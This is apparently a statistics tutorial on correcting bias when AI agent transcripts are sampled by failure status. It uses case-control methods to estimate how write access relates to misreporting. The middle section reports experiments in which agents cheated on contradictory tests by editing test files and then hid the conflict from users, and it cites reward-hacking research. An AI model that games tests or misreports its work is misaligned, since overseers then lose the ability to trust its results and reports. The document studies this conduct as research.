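An odds ratio may not be a suitable summary for measurements such as the length of a report. Under the same conditions, a test for any association is still valid.

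### Does it help to add the primary failure to the regression?

An obvious fix is to regress misreporting on both write access and D. The collector sampled without regard to misreporting or write access within the failures and within the non-failures. The regression compares failures with failures and non-failures with non-failures, so the sampling does not bias it.

The adjusted figure estimates the association between write access and misreporting among runs with the same failure status, but the manager wants the association among all runs. By a theorem that Didelez and colleagues quote, the odds ratio is the same in both failure groups and in the whole population only if D is unrelated to Y given X, or to X given Y. In those two safe cases, the analyst did not need to add D. In other cases, the adjusted figure can be close to the association among all runs or far from it.

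The table compares several estimates in four invented populations. In each, the analyst keeps every failure and an equal number of comparison runs.

| Population | True odds ratio | Pooled sample | Pooled, with D added | Comparison runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2.09 | 2.92 | 2.07 | 1.99 |
| Write access and misreporting unrelated | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Failure risk of 30%, not 10%, when both are present | 2.09 | 7.92 | 4.50 | 1.55 |
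| Write access affects misreporting only by causing failures | 1.07 | 1.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding D works well in the first two populations for two reasons. Failures are rare, so each population is nearly the same as its non-failures. The odds ratio is also similar among failures and non-failures, so combining them does little harm.

The third population violates the second of these conditions. Its failure rate is still only 2%, but the odds ratio is 6.26 among failures and 1.55 among non-failures. A regression with a single slope for write access estimates an odds ratio of 4.50, which is wrong for both groups and for the population as a whole. Allowing a different slope in each group would show the difference, but the analyst would still have to combine the groups in the right proportions.

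Using the comparison runs alone avoids this compromise, but it requires failures to be rare at every combination of write access and misreporting, not just on average. In the third population, 30% of the runs with both features are failures, and leaving them out lowers the odds ratio from 2.09 to 1.55. Using only the comparison runs also discards half the transcripts.

In the fourth population, misreporting occurs in 41.7% of failures and 5.6% of other runs, regardless of access. Write access affects misreporting only by causing more failures. Adding D removes this effect, so the estimate is 1.00. The loss is small here because failures are rare, but it could be most of the association for an agent that failed in half of its runs.

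Brownstein and colleagues warn that the pooled regression, with or without disease status added, produces too many false positives when the disease is not rare and is related to the secondary trait. They add that using only cases or only controls wastes data and may also bias the result. *Genetic effects on the commensal microbiota in inflammatory bowel disease patients*, a study confined to patients, discusses the same risk of bias, since the genetic variants and gut bacteria it compares are both linked to the disease. It gives the disease's low prevalence (no more than 1% of people) and the small effects as reasons to expect little bias, but an analyst of AI failures can't assume that effects are small.

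### How strongly do two misbehaviours go together?

The distortion depends on how much the risk of failure differs between runs with and without the secondary behaviour. Estimating that difference requires recording both behaviours on every run, including those where the primary failure did not occur.

Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, tested 44 model versions from six families on 20 small programming tasks, each under three levels of pressure, for a total of 2,640 runs. Each task came with a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For instance, the specification might ask for a function that recognises palindromes, while one test required the function to reject a well-known palindrome. The instructions said that the task would be accepted only if all the tests passed and that the agent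 must not change the test file.

Here the primary failure D is cheating, which means the agent changed the test file or submitted code that passed the contradictory test. The secondary behaviour Y is leaving the contradiction out of the final report to the user. Every task contains a contradiction that an agent can leave out whether or not it cheated, so Y is well defined on all runs, unlike the disclosure of unsafe acts in Jha and colleagues' study.

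Agents cheated in 1,700 runs (64.4%). The final report disclosed the conflict in 72.8% of honest runs and 18.5% of cheating runs, as measured by a keyword search. The odds of omitting the conflict were about 11.8 times as high when the agent had cheated, which is close to the figure in the invented example.

That figure is probably too high, because the search missed many disclosures. One of the researchers read 120 reports without knowing which model wrote them or whether the search had flagged them. All 60 flagged reports disclosed the conflict, but so did 23 of the 60 unflagged ones. Many of those 23 described the faulty test without using a word such as "conflict". Correcting for this raises the estimated disclosure rate to about 83% in honest runs and 51% in cheating runs, and lowers the odds ratio to about 4.7. The corrected rates rest on only 30 reports for each combination of cheating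 and search result, and the 95% confidence interval for cheating runs is 38% to 65%. Even so, the two misbehaviours clearly go together in this collection of runs.

On the corrected figures, agents left out the conflict in about 49% of cheating runs and 38% of all runs. This gap is much smaller than in the running example (41.7% and 6%), mainly because most of the runs involved cheating.

The experiment also shows how much the choice of X matters. Cheating occurred in 64.7% of runs without pressure, 67.2% when the agent was told that it had failed before, and 61.4% when it was threatened with shutdown. If cheating varies this little with pressure both among reports that disclose the conflict and among those that don't, pressure is close to the second safe case, and sampling by cheating would barely affect its odds ratio with disclosure. The same argument doesn't apply to the model version,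 which accounts for 44% of the variation in cheating.

Even for pressure, the safe case may not hold for every group of models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used the same kind of task with fewer models. The three models that cheated in its main experiment did so more often when told of repeated failure (86%) than when not told (68%).

### Links across runs and links across models

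The 4.7 comes from pooling 44 model versions, but the analyst is studying only one agent. Pooling can create a link between two behaviours that are unrelated in every model. Suppose model A fails in 90% of its runs and misreports in 80%, while model B fails in 10% and misreports in 10%, and that in both models misreporting is independent of failure. With equal numbers of runs from each, misreporting occurs in 73% of failures and 17% of other runs, because a failed run probably came from model A. Within either model alone, D is unrelated to Y, so the pooled regression would be safe for an analyst studying just that model.

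Some of the link that Ozer and colleagues found between cheating and disclosure must come from differences between versions. Versions that cheated more also disclosed less, with a rank correlation of −0.74. Nine of the 44 versions cheated in either all or none of their runs, so they contribute to the pooled comparison but cannot show a link within a version. For example, GPT-5 cheated in every run and never disclosed the conflict according to the keyword search, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and disclosed it in 96.7% of runs.

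The pooled rate can also be badly wrong for a single version. Gemini 2.5 Flash cheated in 35 of its 60 runs and disclosed the conflict in 45. Since only 25 runs were honest, at least 20 of the 35 cheating runs must have included a disclosure. That is at least 57%, compared with 18.5% for all versions together using the same search. Ozer and colleagues have published the data for each run, so anyone could calculate the link between cheating and disclosure within each version that cheated in only some of its runs.

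Ozer and Nti had two AI judges read the agents' reports from all 467 cheating runs. They judged that Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of 83 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 19 of 103, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in none of 120. These judgments cover only runs with D = 1, so they cannot show whether the same models are more open when they do not cheat.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) has the same limitation. It categorises an agent's final report, for example as disclosing a violation or falsely reporting compliance, only for runs in which the agent broke a rule. For each of the six models that broke rules most often, 19 or 20 reports were judged, and no more than nine of them disclosed the violation. The remaining six models all disclosed their violations more often than not. This is evidence about which models both break rules often and fail to disclose it, but it does not show whether a given model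 reports less honestly when it breaks a rule than when it complies.

The software around a model can create the same confusion. The data that Jha and colleagues collected could in principle show how often false claims accompany the other unsafe behaviours, but their published counts list each behaviour separately. Of the 110 false claims they found in runs with GPT-5, 80 occurred when OpenAI's Codex agent tried to open a web page that did not exist. A comparison that ignored the agent software and the type of error would largely describe that one situation.

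Training experiments study yet another kind of link, whether learning one behaviour causes others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward with a baseline trained on the same programming tasks under a stricter grader. It tests for deception about tools, sabotage of oversight and invented facts, and concludes that learning to exploit the reward causes some misaligned behaviour. This helps predict what a change in training might do to a future model, but the distortion formula depends on how the failure risk of one fixed model differs between its runs with and without misreporting.

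Changes in the two behaviours also do not follow a consistent pattern from one version to the next. Between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, cheating fell from 80% to 1.7% and disclosure rose from 50% to 100%. Between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3, cheating rose from 83.3% to 95%, but disclosure also rose, from 20% to 66.7%.

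## How can a secondary estimate be corrected when non-failures were also sampled?

An analyst who has comparison runs as well as failures can correct for the sampling in two main ways. With maximum likelihood, the analyst models how failures and misreporting arise, works out what the sample should look like under that model, and picks the version of the model that best fits the actual sample. With inverse probability weighting, the analyst counts each comparison run as many times as needed to restore the population's proportions, without modelling how failures arise.

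The same corrections are needed when the secondary outcome is a measurement instead of a yes-or-no label. In *Semiparametric estimation in the secondary analysis of case–control studies*, Ma and Carroll (2016) simulated 3,000 studies, each with 500 cases and 500 controls, of a disease that affects about 1% of people. The true slope between a feature and a second measurement was 1. A regression that ignored the sampling gave an average slope of 1.17, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope only 67% of the time.

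### A likelihood for both behaviours

Lin and Zeng (2009) extended the retrospective likelihood to secondary outcomes, with genetic studies in mind. Lutz, Hokanson and Lange (2014), in *An alternative hypothesis testing strategy for secondary phenotype data in case-control genetic*, write it out in full. Each failure contributes the probability of its write access and misreporting together, given that it failed:

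P(X = x, Y = y | D = 1) = P(D = 1 | x, y) × P(Y = y | x) × P(X = x) / P(D = 1)

Each comparison run contributes the same expression with D = 0 in place of D = 1. The expression has four parts.

- P(D = 1 | x, y) is the failure model, a logistic regression in which the log odds of failure are γ0 + γ1x + γ2y.
- P(Y = y | x) is the misreporting model. Its log odds are β0 + β1x, and β1 is the number the analyst wants.
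- P(X = x) describes how common each kind of run is. As in Prentice and Pyke's work, it is unrestricted, so every observed value of X gets its own probability.
- P(D = 1) is a normalising sum, which adds up the numerator over all values of x and y. It equals the failure rate π.

In the running example, the share of failures with both write access and misreporting is 0.10 × 0.08 × 0.5 / 0.012 = 33.3%, which matches the 400 such runs among the 1,200 failures.

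The failure model removes the bias because γ1 and γ2 in the likelihood can account for the surplus of sampled runs with both write access and misreporting. A pooled regression can fit that surplus only by raising β1.

Ordinary logistic regression software cannot maximise this function. For the primary failure, the retrospective likelihood splits into two factors, one of which is the logistic likelihood. In this function, β1 appears in both the numerator and the normalising sum, so the analyst has to estimate all the parts together. If X is continuous, those parts include a separate unknown probability for almost every run.

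Liu and Diao (2026), in *A likelihood approach to proper analysis of secondary outcomes in matched case-control studies*, solve for those probabilities algebraically. That leaves a function of the β's, the γ's and sometimes the failure rate, which a standard optimiser can handle. Analysing a sample of 3,000 took about two seconds on a laptop. Their method also allows for matching. If a company picks failures and comparison runs separately for each type of task, each type gets its own γ0 and β0, while the slopes are the same for all. The groups must be fairly large, so the method does not cover studies that pair each failure with its own comparison run.

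### Three assumptions about the failure rate

Liu and Diao give three versions of the likelihood, which differ in what the analyst assumes about π.

If failures are rare whatever the values of X and Y, then P(D = 0 | x, y) is close to 1 and P(D = 1 | x, y) is close to e^(γ0 + γ1x + γ2y). The factor e^γ0 then cancels between the numerator and the normalising sum, so the analyst doesn't need to know π. The analyst can then treat the comparison runs as a random sample of all runs, and the failures as a sample drawn from all runs with probability proportional to e^(γ1x + γ2y).

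The odds ratio between write access and misreporting must therefore be the same among failures as among comparison runs. When X and Y are both yes-or-no, the rare-failure version, which is a full likelihood analysis, gives exactly the same odds ratio as a regression of misreporting on write access and D (2.07 in the running example). Tchetgen Tchetgen (2013), in *A General Regression Framework for a Secondary Outcome in Case-control Studies*, notes that Lin and Zeng proved an approximate version of this result for normally distributed outcomes, again assuming a rare disease and no interaction between Y and X in the disease model.

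If failures are not rare but π is known, the analyst keeps the exact failure model and requires the normalising sum to equal π. *SPREG*, a University of North Carolina program that implements Lin and Zeng's method, requires the user to enter a disease rate and treats the disease as rare if that rate is below 0.01. The analyst's failure rate of 1.2% is just above that cut-off.

The remaining version estimates the failure rate, π, along with everything else. The primary analysis cannot recover π however many runs the sample contains, and in the running example this version cannot either. For any failure rate between 0 and 100%, mixing the observed failures and comparison runs in that proportion gives a population that would produce exactly the same samples. If π were almost zero, the misreporting rate would be 5.6% and the odds ratio about 2. If π were 40%, the misreporting rate would be 20%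 and the odds ratio about 3, with the same likelihood.

We can estimate π only if the model for Y given X rules out some of these populations. With a yes-or-no feature, an intercept and slope can reproduce any two misreporting rates, so the model rules out none of them. With a continuous feature such as prompt length, the model makes the log odds of misreporting linear in that feature across the whole population. Among comparison runs, the log odds must then curve slightly, because failures have been removed at different rates at different prompt lengths, and the amount of curvature depends on π.

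Ma and Carroll note that, in general, we cannot determine γ0 or the regression of Y on X from a case-control sample without some assumption about how Y depends on X. They prove that for continuous outcomes, assuming a formula for the average of Y at each X can be enough. However, their proof typically relies on how the disease risk behaves at extreme values of X, and write access has none. They also accept that γ0 may be hard to estimate in practice even when it can be determined in theory.

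### How well the three versions work

Liu and Diao tested their method on simulated data with known answers. They created a population of two million people in two strata, with a continuous covariate X and a yes-or-no secondary outcome Y. The true log odds ratio between X and Y was 0.693, so each one-unit increase in X doubled the odds of Y. Each one-unit increase in X also halved the odds of disease, and having the secondary outcome cut those odds to a tenth. They set the disease rate to 1%, 5% or 10%, and for each rate drew 10,000 datasets with 500 cases and 500 controls per stratum.

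The table shows the average error in the log odds ratio and the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

| Method | Bias, 1% disease rate | Coverage | Bias, 10% disease rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression of Y on X | 0.234 | 3% | 0.219 | 6% |
| Regression with D and stratum added | −0.009 | 95% | −0.037 | 90% |
| Likelihood, disease assumed rare | −0.008 | 95% | −0.036 | 91% |
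| Likelihood, disease rate known | −0.006 | 95% | −0.005 | 94% |
| Likelihood, disease rate unknown | 0.034 | 94% | −0.015 | 93% |

At a disease rate of 1%, ordinary regression gives an odds ratio of about 2.5 instead of 2. The distortion formula predicts this upward error when X and Y both lower the risk of disease. Adjusting for stratum alone makes the error slightly worse. The rare-disease likelihood gives about 1.98.

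At a disease rate of 10%, the rare-disease version gives an odds ratio of about 1.93. This error is still small, but coverage falls from 91% to 87% when the samples grow to 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls per stratum, because the intervals narrow while the bias stays about the same. Liu and Diao say that all the new methods' intervals have proper coverage, which seems too favourable for an interval that misses the true value 13% of the time instead of 5%. Coverage is already slightly low at a disease rate of 5%, at 93% in the smaller samples and 92% in the larger ones.

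The unknown-rate version, by contrast, does well at 5%, but at 1% its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.123, while the average reported standard error is only 0.069. The intervals still cover the true value 94% of the time, so the extra spread probably comes from a small share of datasets in which the estimate was far off. The problem disappears with twice the data.

This instability probably has more to do with the bend from which the method infers π. The bend almost vanishes when failures are rare, since removing 1% of the population barely changes what is left, so many values of π fit about equally well. Liu and Diao attribute the instability to the small number of diseased observations when the disease is rare, but that can't be the whole explanation, because every sample had 500 cases per stratum at all three disease rates. Their appendix does say it is unclear whether unknown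 disease rates can be identified at all, and they advise analysts to find out the rate instead of estimating it.

Lutz and colleagues had similar trouble with Lin and Zeng's original method. In simulated data with a 5% disease rate, the likelihood had a clear peak for β0 and β1 but was fairly flat for the parameters of the disease model. When the software failed to converge, they had to run it several times, which could take five minutes to an hour per genetic variant. They suggest screening variants with a faster test of whether X and Y are associated among people with the same disease status, and using the full likelihood only for variants that pass. For AI failures, the screening test has the same weakness as adding D to the regression.

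#### A test on hospital records

All these simulations generated data from the equations that the method assumes. Liu and Diao also ran a harder test on 101,766 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes, where they could calculate the true answer from the full records. The primary outcome was readmission within 30 days, which happened after more than 10% of admissions. The secondary question was whether patients with more than three diagnoses were more likely to stay longer than three days. Liu and Diao repeatedly drew samples matched on age and sex.

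The corrections helped much less here. In the largest samples, ordinary regression overestimated the log odds ratio by 0.233. Adding readmission, age and sex to the regression reduced the error to 0.093, the same as with the known-rate likelihood. The unknown-rate version had a slightly smaller error of 0.084. These remaining errors are around 8% of the log odds ratio in the full records, which was about 1.13, and are smaller than the standard error of 0.13 for a single sample. But they show that knowing the failure rate does not guarantee an unbiased estimate when real data depart from the model.

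### Inverse probability weighting

The analyst can weight each run by one over its chance of entering the dataset, because a run with a 1-in-82 chance represents about 82 runs in the population. When the analyst knows π but not the sampling fractions, Brownstein and colleagues give failures a weight of 1 and comparison runs a weight of f1/f0, which can be calculated from π and the two group sizes, as in the intercept correction. In the running example, f1/f0 is 82.3.

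| Group | Runs in sample | With misreporting | Weight | Runs represented | Misreporting runs represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,200 | 500 | 1 | 1,200 | 500 |
| Comparison runs | 1,200 | 66.8 | 82.3 | 98,800 | 5,500 |
| All | 2,400 | 566.8 | | 100,000 | 6,000 |

The weighted misreporting rate is 6,000/100,000 = 6%, compared with 23.6% in the raw sample. The same calculation gives 8% for runs with write access and 4% for runs without it, which yields the true odds ratio of 2.09.

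The 95% confidence interval for the overall misreporting rate is about 4.7% to 7.3%. A simple random sample of 2,400 runs would have given about 5% to 7%, so oversampling failures made this estimate less precise. Nearly all the information about the overall rate comes from the 1,200 comparison runs, because non-failures make up 98.8% of the population. An analyst who has time to read 2,400 transcripts and wants only the overall misreporting rate should draw most of them from the non-failures.

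An error in π affects these estimates less than it affects the estimated failure risk. If the analyst wrongly took π to be 2.4%, the weight would fall to 40.7, but the estimated misreporting rate would still be 6.4% and the odds ratio 2.18. As long as failures are a small part of the population, their exact share has little effect on estimates for all runs.

Software can understate the standard error of a weighted estimate. If it treats a weight of 82.3 as 82.3 separate runs, it will calculate as though the analyst had read 100,000 transcripts, and the standard error of the log odds ratio will be 0.028 instead of about 0.25. Brownstein and colleagues use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the original data, with replacement, and measures how much the weighted estimate varies between them. Another option is the robust or "sandwich" variance formula, which many statistical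 packages offer for weighted regressions.

Because the weights do not depend on the model for Y, the same method works for almost any secondary outcome. Brownstein and colleagues apply it to ordered categories and to the time until an event. For an AI agent, the ordered category could be the severity of the worst false claim in a report, and the time could be the number of steps before the agent's first false claim.

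### The control-function estimator

Weighting can be imprecise because it uses no information about why runs fail. Sofer and colleagues keep the weights but add some of this information. Like ordinary weighting, their method assumes that inclusion depends only on D and that the failure rate or the sampling fractions are known.

An ordinary weighted regression chooses its coefficients so that the weighted residuals balance out. The residual for a run is Y − μ(X), where μ(X) is the average of Y among all runs with features X. The control-function estimator replaces it with

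Y − μ(X) − δ(X) × [D − r(X)]

where r(X) is the failure risk in the population at X and δ(X) is the gap in the average of Y between failures and non-failures at X. The last term is the control function.

In runs with write access, μ is 8% and r is 1.72%. Misreporting occurs in 46.5% of the failures and 7.3% of the non-failures, so δ is 39.2 percentage points. The formula gives 8 + 39.2 × (1 − 0.0172) = 46.5% for a failure and 8 − 39.2 × 0.0172 = 7.3% for a non-failure. Both values are correct for their groups, and their average over the population is still 8%.

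The extra term doesn't distort the answer because D − r(X) averages zero across all runs with the same X. The term removes noise. Suppose that by chance the sample has too many failures among runs with long prompts. Ordinary weighting would then exaggerate misreporting for long prompts. The control function compares the number of failures with the number the failure model predicts and removes the effect of the excess.

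Tchetgen Tchetgen, who derived the identity behind this estimator, contrasts the estimator with a regression that adds D itself. Adding δ(X)(D − r(X)) instead leaves the slope for the whole population unchanged, so the slope still includes any effect that write access has on misreporting by causing failures.

The gain in precision depends on using a failure model that restricts the patterns that failure risk can follow. If the model for r(X) is flexible enough to fit any pattern, Sofer and colleagues prove that the best estimator of this type is ordinary weighting. The running example would gain nothing, because write access is the only feature and the failure model just reproduces the two observed risks. Precision could improve with several features or a continuous feature.

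In the main simulation, with a disease rate of 12% and 500 cases and 500 controls, the control-function estimator had a lower mean squared error than weighting for every coefficient, with improvements of 17% to 71%. It still improved on weighting for every coefficient when δ(X) was badly simplified, although the confidence intervals for one coefficient were sometimes too narrow. The estimator remains valid if δ(X) is wrong, provided that the models for μ(X) and r(X) are right. In a real study of diabetes, genes and body mass index, its results were almost identical to those from weighting, because no single gene had much effect on either outcome.

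This estimator handles averages and logarithms of averages, but not log odds. For example, it can estimate that write access adds four percentage points to the misreporting rate, or that it doubles the rate, but it does not directly give an odds ratio. Tchetgen Tchetgen's framework allows log odds, but it does not use the weights, so it lacks their protection against a wrong δ(X).

### Choosing between likelihood and weighting

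When its assumptions hold, the likelihood can be much more precise than weighting. In the running example, the rare-failure version of the likelihood has a standard error of 0.12 for the log odds ratio, compared with 0.25 for weighting. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 1.6 to 2.6 with the likelihood and 1.3 to 3.4 with weighting. Weighting would need roughly four times as many transcripts to be as precise.

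Weighting is less precise because only about 67 of the comparison runs involve misreporting, and each counts for 82 runs. The 500 failures with misreporting have almost no influence on the weighted estimate. The likelihood is more precise because it uses those failures too, but this requires assuming that the association between write access and misreporting is about the same among failures as among other runs.

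The assumption enters the likelihood as a failure model without an interaction. The log odds of failure are γ0 + γ1x + γ2y, so write access multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor whether or not the agent misreports. An interaction term, γ3xy, would allow the factor to differ. An interaction is quite plausible for AI agents, because an agent may misreport to hide changes it made to files, and it can only make those changes if it has write access.

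The table shows each method applied to the running example and to the population where the failure risk is 30% instead of 10% when both features are present. The true odds ratio is 2.09 in both.

| Method | Running example | Failure risk of 30% when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, failures assumed rare, no interaction | 2.07 | 4.50 |
| Likelihood, failure rate known, no interaction | 2.16 | 5.19 |
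| Likelihood, failures assumed rare, with interaction | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| Likelihood, failure rate known, with interaction | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Weighting | 2.09 | 2.09 |

Leaving out a strong interaction more than doubles the estimated odds ratio, even when the failure rate is known. Including the interaction but assuming that failures are rare doesn't fix the estimate either, because the information about misreporting then comes only from the comparison runs. The likelihood gives the right estimate in both populations only if it includes the interaction and uses the known failure rate. It then gives exactly the same estimate and standard error as weighting.

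Tapsoba, Kooperberg and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Estimation for Secondary Trait Association in Case-Control Genetic Studies*, found the same pattern in simulations. They created cohorts of 10,000 people, kept every case and drew an equal number of controls, about 500 of each. The secondary outcome was yes-or-no, and in the comparisons below the genetic variant had no effect on it. A test at the 5% level should therefore have found an association in about 5% of datasets.

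| Disease model | Method | Bias | Variance | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | Likelihood | 0.001 | 0.015 | 4.6% |
| No interaction | Weighting | −0.001 | 0.037 | 5.2% |
| Interaction | Likelihood, interaction included | 0.011 | 0.023 | 5.0% |
| Interaction | Likelihood, interaction left out | 0.244 | 0.012 | 60.4% |
| Interaction | Weighting | 0.010 | 0.025 | 5.0% |

Without an interaction, the likelihood estimate has less than half the variance of the weighted estimate. Most of this advantage disappears when there is an interaction and the likelihood includes it. If the likelihood omits the interaction, the estimate looks more precise than in either of those cases, but it shows a false association in 60% of datasets. Tapsoba and colleagues also found that omitting even a small interaction produced many false positives.

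The analyst can check for an interaction by regressing D on write access, misreporting and their product. The interaction is easy to detect in the population with the 30% risk, where 2,000 failures and 2,000 comparison runs give an estimated factor of about 4, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 6.6. In the running example, the estimated factor is 1.05, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 1.9. An analyst who drops the interaction because this result is not significant is assuming, with little evidence, that there is no interaction.

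Sofer and colleagues mention a compromise, a weighted average of two likelihood estimates that assume different disease models. When an interaction seems unlikely, this could recover some precision without relying completely on there being none.

#### Other errors in the model

The likelihood method's false positive rate also rose, to 21.6%, when Tapsoba and colleagues left a confounding variable out of the disease model. Leaving out an interaction was worse, and the error rate doubled only when the omitted confounder had a fairly strong effect on the disease. Weighting was unaffected because it doesn't use a disease model.

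The model for Y given X can also be wrong. This cannot happen with one yes-or-no feature and a yes-or-no outcome, but it is a serious concern for measurements such as the length of a report. *Secondary Analysis of Case-Control Data* warns that the most efficient estimates are not robust to errors in this model. Tapsoba and colleagues assumed a normal distribution for an outcome that had somewhat heavier tails. When the genetic variant had a real effect, coverage of the likelihood's 95% intervals fell to 72%. In one of Sofer and colleagues' simulations, coverage was 50% for Lin and Zeng's method and about 95% for both weighting and the control-function estimator.

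The coefficients from a weighted fit describe the true relationship only if the model for Y is correct. But even if the model is wrong, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, weighting with enough data gives the same answer as fitting that model to every run in the population. Survey statisticians call this property design consistency, and the likelihood approach does not guarantee it.

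When a company knows how many runs its monitor screened and how many it flagged, weighting is the better main analysis for AI transcripts, because the company can calculate the weights without modelling the agent's failures. The likelihood method is most attractive when comparison runs are scarce and there is good reason to think the interaction is small.

### Conditions that both methods share

Both methods need a sample of non-failures as well as failures. If f0 is zero, the weight for a non-failure is undefined, and the likelihood has no comparison runs to separate the failure model from the misreporting model.

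Inclusion must also depend on D alone. Suppose that whoever saved the comparison runs was twice as likely to keep one if it involved misreporting, perhaps because those transcripts looked interesting. Weighting every comparison run by 82.3 would then give a misreporting rate of 10.9% instead of 6%. The likelihood would also be wrong, because it doesn't account for selection on Y within the non-failures. If inclusion depends on other recorded features in a known way, the analyst can give each kind of run its own weight, or treat task types as separate strata in the likelihood.

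The analyst also needs a failure rate that is known, negligible, or possible to estimate. Weighting and the control-function estimator normally require a known rate. If the rate is negligible at every combination of features, the comparison runs represent nearly the whole population. The analyst can estimate the rate from the likelihood if the model for the secondary behaviour restricts the possible populations enough and the sample is large.

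## What can be learned when only failures were collected?

The analyst actually has only the 1,200 flagged transcripts, with no comparison runs. Everything they show about misreporting is in this table.

| Write access (X) | Failures without misreporting | Failures with misreporting | Share with misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 100 | 29.4% |
| 1 | 460 | 400 | 46.5% |
| All | 700 | 500 | 41.7% |

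The counts show how misreporting varies with write access among failures. With one further assumption, they also give the odds ratio between misreporting and write access among all runs. But they barely constrain the overall rate of misreporting, because the same counts could come from an agent that hardly ever misreports or from one that nearly always does.

### Why the earlier corrections fail

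The Prentice-Pyke method compares failures with non-failures, but here only failures were collected. Write access occurs in 860 of the 1,200 failures, giving odds of 2.53 among failures. In the invented population, 49.7% of non-failures also have write access, so the odds ratio is 2.56. If 90% of non-failures had it, the same flagged transcripts would correspond to an odds ratio of 0.28, and write access would be associated with fewer failures instead of more.

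An analyst who runs the regression anyway will have D equal to 1 in every row, so the model can fit the data almost perfectly with any slope, as long as the intercept is large enough.

Weighting fails less visibly because it still produces a number. Brownstein and colleagues would give comparison runs a large weight, but there are none in the data. The failures all have a weight of 1, so the weighted misreporting rate is the same as the raw rate, 41.7%.

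The analyst might try weighting the failures by their features instead. If half of all runs in the company's logs have write access, the analyst can weight the failures to match. The estimate is then 38.0%, the average of 29.4% and 46.5%, which is still more than six times the true rate. The weighting corrects the mix of access levels, but every run in the weighted sample is still a failure.

*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) quotes a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues (2014) on when a selected sample is enough. Unless the analyst assumes a particular form for the relationships, the distribution of Y given some features can be recovered if and only if Y is unrelated to selection once those features are held fixed. In a failure-only sample, selection depends entirely on failure, so misreporting would have to be equally common among failures and non-failures with the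 same access. This is the first of the two safe cases for a pooled sample. The running example does not meet this condition, since the misreporting rate with write access is 46.5% among failures and 7.3% among non-failures.

Other fields have the same problem. The same review mentions studies of racial bias based on police records, which include only people officers decided to stop. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) applies a related theorem on causal effects to three diagrams of how selection might work, and finds that the effect is not recoverable in any of them. Some quantities become recoverable when the analyst adds outside data that are free of selection, and *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) studies this setting.

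The likelihood for both behaviours runs out of equations. Even without an interaction, the invented population has six unknowns:

- the share of runs with write access;
- the misreporting rate at each of the two levels of access;
- the failure risk with neither write access nor misreporting; and
- the two factors by which write access and misreporting multiply that risk.

The table of failures gives three independent proportions. A known failure rate would add a fourth equation, and a log of how many runs had write access would add a fifth, but the analyst would still be one equation short.

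### What the failures do determine

Bayes' rule shows exactly which piece is missing. Among runs with the same level of access,

odds of misreporting among failures = odds of misreporting among all runs × P(D = 1 | x, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | x, Y = 0)

The last factor is a risk ratio, the risk of failure with misreporting divided by the risk without it. In the running example it is 10 at both levels of access. Suppose that, as here, the risk ratio is the same for every x, and write its logarithm as c. Suppose also that the log odds of misreporting in the population are b0 + b1x. Taking logs of the equation gives

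logit P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1) = b0 + c + b1x

where logit means log odds. The slope b1 comes through unchanged, while the intercept b0 appears only in a sum with c.

In the example, b0 is log(2,000/48,000) = −3.18, c is log(10) = 2.30 and b1 is 0.74. A logistic regression of misreporting on write access among the failures gives a slope of 0.74, which is the true odds ratio of 2.09 (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 2.7). The fitted intercept is log(100/240) = −0.88, which equals b0 + c. The failures would be the same if b0 were −0.88 and the risk ratio were 1, or if b0 were −4.79 and the risk ratio were 50.

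This problem resembles the intercept problem in the primary analysis but is harder to solve, because c is a property of the agent and knowing π does not determine it. In the primary analysis, the unwanted term came from the sampling, and knowing π was enough to remove it.

An odds ratio without an intercept also does not determine how far apart the underlying rates are. If the risk ratio were 2, the misreporting rates would be 17.2% without write access and 30.3% with it, a gap of 13 percentage points. At the true risk ratio of 10, they are 4% and 8%. At 50, they would be 0.8% and 1.7%, a gap of less than one point. The odds ratio is 2.09 in all three cases, so even if the association is causal, the analyst cannot tell whether removing write access would prevent many false reports or hardly any.

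### When the odds ratio is wrong

The slope survives only if the risk ratio is the same with and without write access. In general,

failure-only odds ratio = population odds ratio × P(D = 1 | 1, 1) P(D = 1 | 0, 0) / [P(D = 1 | 1, 0) P(D = 1 | 0, 1)]

where the two numbers after each bar are the values of X and Y. The factor on the right measures the interaction between write access and misreporting in causing failures. In the running example it is (0.10 × 0.005) / (0.01 × 0.05) = 1.

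If the failure risk is 30% instead of 10% when both features are present, the factor is 3. The number of failures with both features then rises from 400 to 1,200, and the failure-only odds ratio is 6.26, although the population value is still 2.09. The 95% confidence interval would be about 4.8 to 8.1, so the estimate would look quite precise. No analysis of the failures alone could detect the problem, because a population with an odds ratio of 6.26 and no interaction could produce the same table. The regression check for an interaction requires comparison runs.

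#### The case-only design in genetics

Geneticists use this equation the other way round. In a case-only study, they recruit only people with a disease and measure how often a gene and an exposure, such as smoking, occur together. *Non‐hierarchical logistic models and case‐only designs for assessing susceptibility* (Piegorsch, Weinberg and Taylor, 1994) shows that this gives a valid estimate of the interaction if the gene and the exposure occur independently in the population and the disease is rare. The estimate is also more precise than one from cases and controls together.

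Geneticists thus assume that the population odds ratio is 1 and attribute any association among cases to an interaction, whereas the analyst of AI failures assumes that there is no interaction and attributes any association among failures to the population. Cases alone reveal only the product of the population odds ratio and the interaction factor. *Case-only approach applied in environmental epidemiology* (Moon and Kim, 2022) repeats two examples of this. In one, the population odds ratio is 1 and the interaction factor is 2.5, so the odds ratio among cases is 2.5. In the other, the population odds ratio is 2 and there is no interaction, so the odds ratio among cases is 2.

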